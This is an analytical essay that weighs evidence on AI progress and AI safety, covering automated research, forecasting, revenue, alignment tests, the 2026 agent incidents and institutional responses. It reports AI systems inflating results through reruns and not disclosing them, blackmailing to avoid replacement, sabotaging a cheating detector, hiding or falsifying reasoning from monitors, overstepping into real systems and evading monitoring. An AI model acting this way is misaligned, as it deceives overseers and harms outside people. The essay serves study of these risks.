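A month before METR's report, Epoch AI published a test that seemed to support the opposite conclusion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

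On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But Sol's method made training much slower, and after allowing for that the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's write-up didn't mention its own.

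The human method was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still didn't fully solve the task. This suggests that models have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. Kapoor and Narayanan took part in a similar study, described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

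These tests are consistent with METR's estimate. An assistant can greatly speed up an expert who chooses the ideas and catches the mistakes, yet fail without that expert. Anthropic's staff also use stronger models than the ones Epoch AI tested. Together, the findings suggest that AI is helping people make progress much faster but is not yet making much progress on its own. Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than those of a year ago would have done, and they plan to repeat the test.

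### How far this should move a judge

In September, before METR reported, Narayanan argued that delegating tasks to AI does not amount to automating a whole process, that automating a process need not make progress faster, and that faster progress need not lead to an intelligence explosion. He cites software engineering as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but these companies still need engineers. They release new versions moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their customers are better off. He also suspects that researchers who use similar models will have increasingly similar ideas.

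If METR is right that automation at Anthropic has sped up measured progress, one of those distinctions has partly failed. METR's finding would also rule out a result that would have counted heavily against the *AI 2027* team, in which AI did nearly all the coding but research stayed less than twice as fast. Narayanan can reply that benchmark scores are not progress in the sense he cares about, and Hong's and Naam's findings lend that reply some support.

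A judge can estimate the factor roughly. Suppose the imminent-superintelligence school had given a 1.7-fold speed-up by November a 4 per cent chance, and the normal-technology school had given it 1 per cent. If the speed-up were certain, the factor would be 4. But METR might be mistaken. Suppose it would report such a result half the time when the speed-up was real and 1 per cent of the time when it wasn't. The probability of the report is then

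0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.030

for the first school and

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.015

for the second, so the factor is 2. With a 3 per cent rate of false alarms it would be only 1.4. A factor of about 2 in favour of the imminent-superintelligence school seems fair, and it should grow if other evaluators confirm the result with data they can publish. Epoch AI's test takes a little of that back, perhaps a factor of 1.2, since the normal-technology school was more confident that agents would fail without supervision.

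Narayanan and Kapoor admit that recursive self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. It hasn't fully happened, because people still direct the research, but evidence that makes it more likely should already shift their view somewhat. Suppose they give recursive self-improvement a 10 per cent chance of happening in the next five years, and think their thesis is 60 per cent likely to be wrong if it happens and 20 per cent likely to be wrong if it doesn't. Their overall chance of being wrong is then 24 per cent. If METR's report leads them to raise the 10 per cent to 25, their overall chance of being wrong rises to 30 per cent.

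The AI as Normal Technology guide also argues that bottlenecks outside AI would still limit progress. This is convincing for hospitals and courts but less so for AI research, because an AI company can use a new model the day it exists, without waiting for a customer or a regulator. AI research might still be limited by the supply of chips, the time experiments take, and the need for real-world data. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

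Lifland and colleagues drew a much stronger conclusion. All of them now expect that in 2027 an AI company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human team and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They reached similar dates by several methods, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because most of the methods rely on information about Anthropic. One extrapolates staff's reports of their own productivity, another extrapolates the company's chart of automated tasks, and others use METR's assessment of the company. If Anthropic is unusual or its data are misleading, the resulting errors would affect most of these methods at once.

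The new forecast is especially useful for judging the rival schools because it makes the end of 2027 a real test. The *AI 2027* team has now largely abandoned the expectation it shared with Narayanan and Kapoor, that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so such a slowdown would be a fair excuse for a missed prediction.

### Forecasting world events

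Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The other school expects AI to eventually surpass people at this and everything else.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices, and others come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. On the platform questions, a system from Cassi AI became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

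"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". For Cassi AI the p-value was 0.41, so two equally good forecasters would often differ by at least as much through chance alone. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind it was about 0.15, which is too high to rule out equality but hardly establishes it. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has a commercial reason to object, but most of its objections are sound. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and seldom updated their answers. They normally work in teams, which are more accurate. The institute has to adjust statistically for the AI systems answering different questions, and it concedes that this adjustment gets less reliable with time. Some of the platform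 questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, have little to do with geopolitics.

Some AI systems may also be copying market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. In a Financial Times test on American interest rates, an AI system did about as well as the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat both the market and the AI in September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100 per cent and the AI was below 90 at one point. The advantage was small, because saying 100 instead of 90 per cent gains only 0.15 bits when the event happens, and the penalty would have been infinite if it hadn't.

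Parity between AI and the best human forecasters is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would have no meaningful lead. If geopolitical events are hard for anyone to predict, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI to catch up with the best forecasters and then stop. The other school would expect AI to overtake them eventually, but it would also have to reach parity first, so both views fit roughly the present result.

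The speed is a little more informative. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in February 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Superforecasters were then almost 50 per cent more accurate than the nearest AI system on the platform questions, but within months one system had passed them. Some superforecasters had warned that an early win would mean little, because one of the many systems entered would eventually come out ahead by luck, so a factor of about 1.1 in favour of the imminent-superintelligence school is enough. A fairer comparison would use live teams of superforecasters, questions about politics and war, and a winning margin fixed beforehand. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026, though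 Good Judgment fears that it will repeat the old design.

### Revenue, work and jobs

Both schools say the economic evidence supports them, partly because they look at different parts of it. The imminent-superintelligence school points to revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also uses revenue to forecast when AI will replace human programmers.

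The rising growth rate may only reflect Anthropic's increasing share of the two companies' combined revenue. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold and Anthropic tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold when Anthropic starts with a fifth of it and 6.75-fold when Anthropic starts with half. The important question is whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it is the larger company.

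The normal-technology school points to AI's limited uptake and economic effect. A hundred billion dollars is less than a thousandth of the world's economic output. At the end of 2025, people used AI for only 5.7 per cent of their work tasks, and that use could range from checking a sentence to writing a whole report. Todd found no large effect on economic growth or employment. Software, where AI use is heaviest, has become more productive in that companies release more code, but Narayanan finds the benefit to users unclear.

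Both accounts are compatible with current revenue and employment. Buyers will pay for a tool that helps programmers, whose work has few legal barriers and gives quick feedback, long before the tool changes most jobs. *AI 2027* also said that AI would spread gradually until strong AGI existed, so the lack of mass unemployment is almost no evidence against it and little evidence for the normal-technology school. Revenue did exceed the forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no forecast, but a technology that takes decades to spread would more often start slowly. A factor of 1.2 or 1.3 in favor of the imminent-superintelligence school seems fair for revenue, and about 1 for jobs.

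Continued growth would make this evidence stronger. Eightfold growth each year would raise sales from $100 billion in July 2026 to $6.4 trillion by July 2028, more than a twentieth of world output. At the 2024 rate of 3.2-fold a year, sales would reach about $1 trillion. Sales that large would probably require AI to do a lot of work outside software.

### What to look for by 2028

The factors in the table come from rough guesses at each school's probabilities. The first row, for example, assumes 60 and 4 per cent. Neither school has approved these guesses, and both should have the chance to replace them before the results arrive. The deadline for each row is the end of 2028 unless otherwise stated. The first two rows overlap a good deal, so nobody should multiply their factors together.

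| Observation | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human team and no AI, by the end of 2027 | Imminent superintelligence, by 15 | Normal technology, by 2.5 |
| Evaluators who can publish their data find that AI has made overall progress at least four times as fast | Imminent superintelligence, by 8 | Normal technology, by 2 |
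| Evaluators find that progress at Anthropic has fallen back to about its rate before October 2025, with no deliberate slowdown | Normal technology, by 4 | Imminent superintelligence, by 1.5 |
| Agents working alone invent a training method as good as a recent human one they haven't seen | Imminent superintelligence, by 2 | Normal technology, by 3.5 |
| AI beats live teams of superforecasters on geopolitical questions by a margin fixed beforehand | Imminent superintelligence, by 6 | Normal technology, by 2 |
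| AI does most of the work of a large regulated profession, such as medicine | Imminent superintelligence, by 10 | Normal technology, by 1.2 |
| AI companies' annual revenue passes $3 trillion | Imminent superintelligence, by 4 | Normal technology, by 1.5 |
| AI reaches expert level on another benchmark from 2025 | Neither | Neither, unless many benchmarks hold out |
| AI solves another famous problem in mathematics | Neither | Neither |
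| AI still sometimes fails to book the right flight | Neither | Neither |
| Unemployment stays near its usual level through 2027 | Neither | Depends on whether AI caused the rise |

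## Weigh evidence on model behaviour and human control

An AI system that can do research alone might be easy to control, and a much weaker one might do serious harm. To judge how dangerous AI is, we have to look at how models behave in tests and in use, whether engineers can correct the faults they find, and what companies and governments do when something goes wrong. We have far more of this evidence than we did in 2023, but much of it fits the views of more than one school.

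### What each school should expect

The default-catastrophe school expects good behaviour that doesn't last. Soares has described a "sharp left turn", the point at which a system becomes generally capable. He expects its abilities to carry over better than its alignment, breaking many of the properties its makers relied on.

Other researchers, including many who work on safety at AI companies, think alignment is hard but achievable. *AI 2027* is close to this view, since only one of its two endings is a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect models to stay misaligned but think people can control them without much difficulty.

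The table is a reconstruction from published statements.

| Observation | Default catastrophe | Hard but workable | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's models misbehave in some tests | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Simple fixes remove the known faults | Yes, until systems are strong enough | Yes, but stronger models need more work | Often, though control doesn't depend on it |
| People catch and contain harmful actions | For now | Mostly, with a serious effort | Nearly always, with sensible precautions |
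| People control systems far more capable than themselves | No, and the failure may be sudden | Perhaps | Yes |

The first row can't separate the schools. The last row would separate them best, but nobody can observe it yet.

*Core views on AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) was an early attempt to list the possibilities. In its optimistic case, existing training methods are largely sufficient for alignment. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, people cannot control a system that is broadly more intelligent than they are, and so must not build one. Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits none of these cases well, because they think the risk is small but do not think that training solves alignment.

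Anthropic also warned that the most pessimistic case might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. It concluded that it should act as if the situation might be pessimistic until it had enough evidence otherwise. That rule is sensible for a company that could cause a disaster, but it doesn't indicate how likely each case is.

### Two researchers who agree about today's models

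Evan Hubinger and Jan Leike, who both work on alignment at Anthropic, have published their reasons for hope and worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but worries that the hard part hasn't begun. People can still find and correct faults by reading a record of what a model did and deciding whether it was acceptable. They won't be able to once models act in ways too complex to follow.

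In early 2024 Hubinger estimated the chance of catastrophic problems from three ways in which training could give a model bad goals. His estimate was 5 to 10 per cent for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and 10 to 15 per cent for later training that accidentally brings out a malicious character the model learned from that text. His highest estimate was 20 to 25 per cent, for training on long real-world tasks such as running a business, because gathering money and influence helps with almost any such task. Two years later he had lowered the first estimate to 1 to 5 per cent, since larger models had not developed goals from prediction alone. He thought engineers had met only an easy version of the second problem and had barely met the third.

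We can work out roughly how much this good news should matter. If the three problems were independent, the midpoints of his original ranges would give a chance of

1 − 0.925 × 0.875 × 0.775 = 37 per cent

that at least one was catastrophic. Changing the first midpoint from 7.5 to 3 per cent lowers the total only to 34. Hubinger didn't add the figures up himself, and the problems probably aren't independent. But the sum shows how someone can accept two years of reassuring evidence and remain nearly as worried as before.

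Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, is more hopeful. Early in 2025 several new models lied or cheated at programming tests so often that he wrote a worried internal memo, which he now thinks was too pessimistic. Anthropic measures alignment with an AI auditor that tries to get a model to misbehave, for example by threatening to shut it down, while a second AI grades the result. By this measure, which Leike calls very imperfect, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Simple changes to the training data were often enough to improve a model's behaviour.

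Leike accepts that nobody has solved the problem for superhuman systems. He plans to build an AI about as good at alignment research as people, check its work while people can still understand it, and have it work out how to align its successors. Hubinger also supports this plan but warns that aligning the automated researcher may itself require solving some of the hard problems, and that a race between companies may leave too little time.

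A reader of Leike's post also objected that science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes, while copies of one model will tend to make the same ones. Epoch AI's test of automated research gives this worry some support, since both models in it repeated training runs to make their results look better. An AI that did this in alignment research could convince people that an unsafe method worked.

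The improvement during 2025 is evidence against the view that present models would resist correction. It is only weak evidence against the default-catastrophe school, which expects fixes to work at this stage. If that school had given such an improvement a 50 per cent chance and those who hold the workable view had given it 65 per cent, the improvement would favour the workable view by a factor of 1.3.

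### Misbehaviour that nobody trained for

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) looks back on the best-known experiment, from 2025. Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email account. In one version, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Models from every major developer sometimes threatened to reveal the affair, and the highest rate was 96 per cent.

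Critics pointed out that the researchers had written the story so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to avoid replacement. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might simply continue the plot. Anthropic has since moved towards a similar explanation. The company now traces the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to survive, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

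This explanation makes the result less mysterious, but a blackmail threat can harm a company even if the model took the idea from fiction. Claude Opus 4 also resorted to blackmail more often when it stated that the situation was real (55 per cent of runs) than when it stated that it was in a test (6.5 per cent). The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. Still, the gap is worrying because it suggests that tests a model can recognise will make it look safer than it is.

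A second experiment did not rely on a story. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic paper on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks of the kind used to develop Claude. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious people and hide its aims, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

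Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting was more effective. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The experiment therefore supports both camps, since a routine kind of training produced broad misbehaviour and a sentence or two of instructions removed most of it.

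The 12 per cent figure doesn't measure how often commercial models sabotage code, because the researchers supplied the cheats and chose tasks where those cheats would work. Much of this research uses "model organisms", models in which researchers deliberately produce a fault to study it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains that the name refers to species such as the fruit fly. Biologists can use fruit flies to learn how a disease works, but not how many people have it.

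Correcting one fault may leave related ones in place. Leike reports that behaviour like the blackmail fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests from September 2025. In 2026 Anthropic published four case studies in which agents altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf. Passing a test that engineers have trained against is weaker evidence than passing a new one.

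The complaint about artificial settings doesn't apply to METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests of ability, 24 from published company documents, and two from companies that asked not to be named. In 25 cases the agent went beyond its task and deceived someone about it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case, because no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs.

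That conclusion offers limited reassurance, because an agent that had erased its traces would probably not be in the catalogue. METR itself can't rule out far worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. The count is also a poor way to compare companies, because it mainly reflects how much each one publishes. Anthropic published 21 of the 24 public cases.

### The incidents of 2026

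In 2026 some of this behaviour affected real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected to the real internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the mild reading, that no model had decided to break out.

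That reading is only partly right. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still went ahead. But the models kept to the exercise they were given, did not try to hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop. This looks more like excessive zeal than a secret goal. Zeal alone could still lead a sufficiently powerful system to do great damage, but engineers can find a fault more easily when the model does not conceal it.

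The incidents are more informative about human control. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It missed a fourth, from January, because the search did not include some relevant transcripts, and staff found it only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. So the company could eventually account for what its models had done, but it took seven months to notice one of the cases.

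The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent) and affected real people and organisations. The safeguards that normally limit such behaviour were switched off for the test, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, but it is high for an exercise designed by professionals.

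In October Anthropic described a milder set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own browsing. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. In one case, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

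These incidents count somewhat against the claim that control isn't particularly hard. The precautions that failed were basic, such as keeping a test disconnected from the internet, and the organisations that got them wrong specialise in AI safety. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that every new technology has accidents, that the damage was small, and that the repairs were ordinary security measures. Suppose people who think control is fairly easy would have given a year with such incidents a 40 per cent chance, and people who think it is hard would have given it 70 per cent. The incidents then favour the view that control is hard by a factor of about 1.75. The factor is close to 1 between the default-catastrophe school and those who think alignment is workable, since both expected incidents like these.

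The most alarming report, and the hardest to check, is Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described internal models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. A year earlier, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had concluded for Anthropic that its models of summer 2025 carried a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that would contribute to a catastrophe. Hubinger had also become more pessimistic about the pace of development, writing in September 2026 that it was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe".

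Hubinger argued in 2025 that misaligned models were easy to detect because they stated their bad reasoning openly. But Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy human monitors. If that is correct, the harder version of the problem has started to appear, though researchers must have detected this behaviour to know about it.

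The employees' inside knowledge gives their opinions some weight, but the two companies employ thousands of people, many of whom took the job because they were already worried about AI. Suppose a reporter could find two dozen such sources 80 per cent of the time if the internal models are hard to control, and 40 per cent of the time if they aren't. The report would then double the odds that the models are hard to control. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Neither reply, as Mills reports it, contradicts the employees' main claim.

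### When good behaviour counts as evidence

Finding a fault in a model can suggest that AI is dangerous or that its faults can be caught, while good behaviour can suggest that the model is safe or that it is hiding its faults. To resolve this ambiguity, evaluators can estimate the probability of concealment before the test.

Suppose a safe model passes a certain test 95 per cent of the time. A dangerous model passes half the time if it does not try to hide, and every time if it does. The value of the test then depends on how likely a dangerous model is to hide.

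| Chance that a dangerous model hides | Chance that it passes | A pass favours safety by | A failure favours danger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.3 | 5 |
| 90% | 95% | 1 | 1 |

In the first two rows the test is worth running, and a failure is much more informative than a pass. In the last row the test is worthless. Someone who dismisses every pass because a dangerous model would almost certainly hide cannot consistently cite failures as signs of danger. If the chance of hiding were 95 per cent, a dangerous model would fail half as often as a safe one, so a failure would favour safety by 2 to 1. People who cite the blackmail experiment as proof of danger and dismiss the later improvement as deception are using the first row to interpret the experiment and the last row to interpret the improvement.

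Researchers can sometimes measure concealment directly. Anthropic found and removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to notice when it was being tested. If the model had been behaving well only because it noticed the tests, its behaviour should have got worse. Leike reports that it became less aware of tests and less misaligned, and he concludes that awareness played a fairly minor part in the year's improvement. This is better evidence than another passed test would have been, because safety and concealment implied opposite results. However, the result covers only one model, and the change in training data may have improved its behaviour for some unrelated reason.

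Counting the faults that people catch has a similar flaw, because the count depends on both how often models misbehave and how much of that misbehaviour monitors detect. Suppose a company catches 30 serious faults in a year. It can then ask a team to plant 20 faults and see how many its monitors find. If they find 15, they probably catch about three quarters of all faults, so the real total is around 40. If they find three, the total is around 200. Planted faults may be easier to find than those a clever model tries to hide, so either estimate could be too low.

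METR and the research group Redwood have tried something like this at OpenAI. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that two researchers spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it, and learned that the company had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring. If it had caught few faults before that change, that would have been weak evidence of good behaviour.

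The default-catastrophe school can also avoid being tested by leaving the date of the sharp left turn open. Suppose its members are sure that alignment will break somewhere in the next six generations of models, and think each equally likely. Three generations without a break would then be half as likely on their view as on the view that no break is coming, a factor of 2 against them. Five would give a factor of 6. If they say instead that the break could come anywhere in the next hundred generations, three without a break would give a factor of only 1.03, and evidence could barely count against their view in the time anyone has to decide.

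Supporters of the theory may still be right. If the danger begins at a threshold, behaviour below it is poor evidence about behaviour above it, just as a bridge that carries cars safely may collapse under a train. But an engineer can calculate the weight at which the bridge should fail. Supporters could at least name a level of ability, such as running a company for a year or doing alignment research better than any person, at which they would be surprised if a model still accepted correction.

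The normal-technology view can become immune to evidence in the opposite way. If its supporters take every accident as evidence that institutions learn from accidents, and every quiet year as evidence that there was little to fear, only a catastrophe could count against the view. They should say how large an accident, or how long a delay in discovering one, would show that the technology is not easy to control.

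### Society's response as evidence

The schools also disagree about whether people will act in time. Narayanan thinks people are on track to do so, while the default-catastrophe school expects governments and companies to do far too little.

AI companies have done more than many people expected in 2023. On 29 September 2026, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Anthropic reports in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff now have access much like that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside groups access on narrower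 terms.

Several American states have gone further and passed laws. California already requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. From January 2027, New York will require incident reports within 72 hours and can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a summary by The Paypers. At its September 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, which could be too late to matter if the AI Futures Project is right about the speed of automation.

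A judge shouldn't simply count such measures, because a strong response can mean either that institutions work well or that the danger has become obvious. It is more useful to ask whether a measure has ever made a company give something up. There is some evidence that this has happened. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also suspended outside security tests of unreleased models, and that OpenAI had paused some work for safety reasons. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that detects a model trying to escape a test, blocks the action and alerts a person.

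The normal-technology school predicts ordinary corrections like these, so a factor of perhaps 1.3 in its favour seems fair on whether institutions respond. But the pauses were temporary and voluntary, and they followed harm to outsiders. Responses to small mistakes also can't test the default-catastrophe school's main claim, which is that this kind of learning will fail when the first serious mistake leaves no chance to recover.

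If the next few years go well, people will be tempted to credit audits and monitoring systems or to call them unnecessary, because of the preparedness paradox. Supporters of these measures should therefore write down now which failures each one ought to catch.

### What should move each school

The following observations would be more useful than another alarming test result that engineers then fix. Each might appear by 2030.

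| Observation | Who should change their mind |
|---|---|
| Through several generations, models that do alignment research better than people keep accepting correction, and monitors catch nearly all planted faults | The default-catastrophe school should become less confident |
| Fixes that worked on one model repeatedly fail on the next, and each replacement takes longer to find | Those who think alignment is workable should become more pessimistic |
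| Researchers find that a model behaved well in tests only because it recognised them, after the usual checks had missed this | Everyone who relied on those tests should discount them |
| An AI agent operates outside its developer's control for weeks, despite a competent effort to stop it | The normal-technology authors should give up the claim that control is fairly easy |
| An outside evaluator's findings stop a profitable release for months | The default-catastrophe school should think better of society's response |

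The fourth row is close to the best crux from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, which was whether evaluators would find that a leading model can copy itself and avoid being shut down. METR's catalogue partly answers this question for early 2026. In some incidents, agents came close to taking the steps needed to set up a small unauthorised copy of themselves, but keeping such a copy running against a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond any ability METR had observed.

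Models have become much stronger since then, and Mills's sources describe systems that are hard to contain. But anonymous accounts can't settle the question, because it requires a finding by evaluators, which METR's staff inside Anthropic are now well placed to make. A positive finding would show that a model could escape, but not that it would try. The median sceptic in 2023 expected such a finding to raise their estimate of the risk to 1 per cent. Sceptics should now say how much higher their estimate would be if a model did these things without anyone asking it to.
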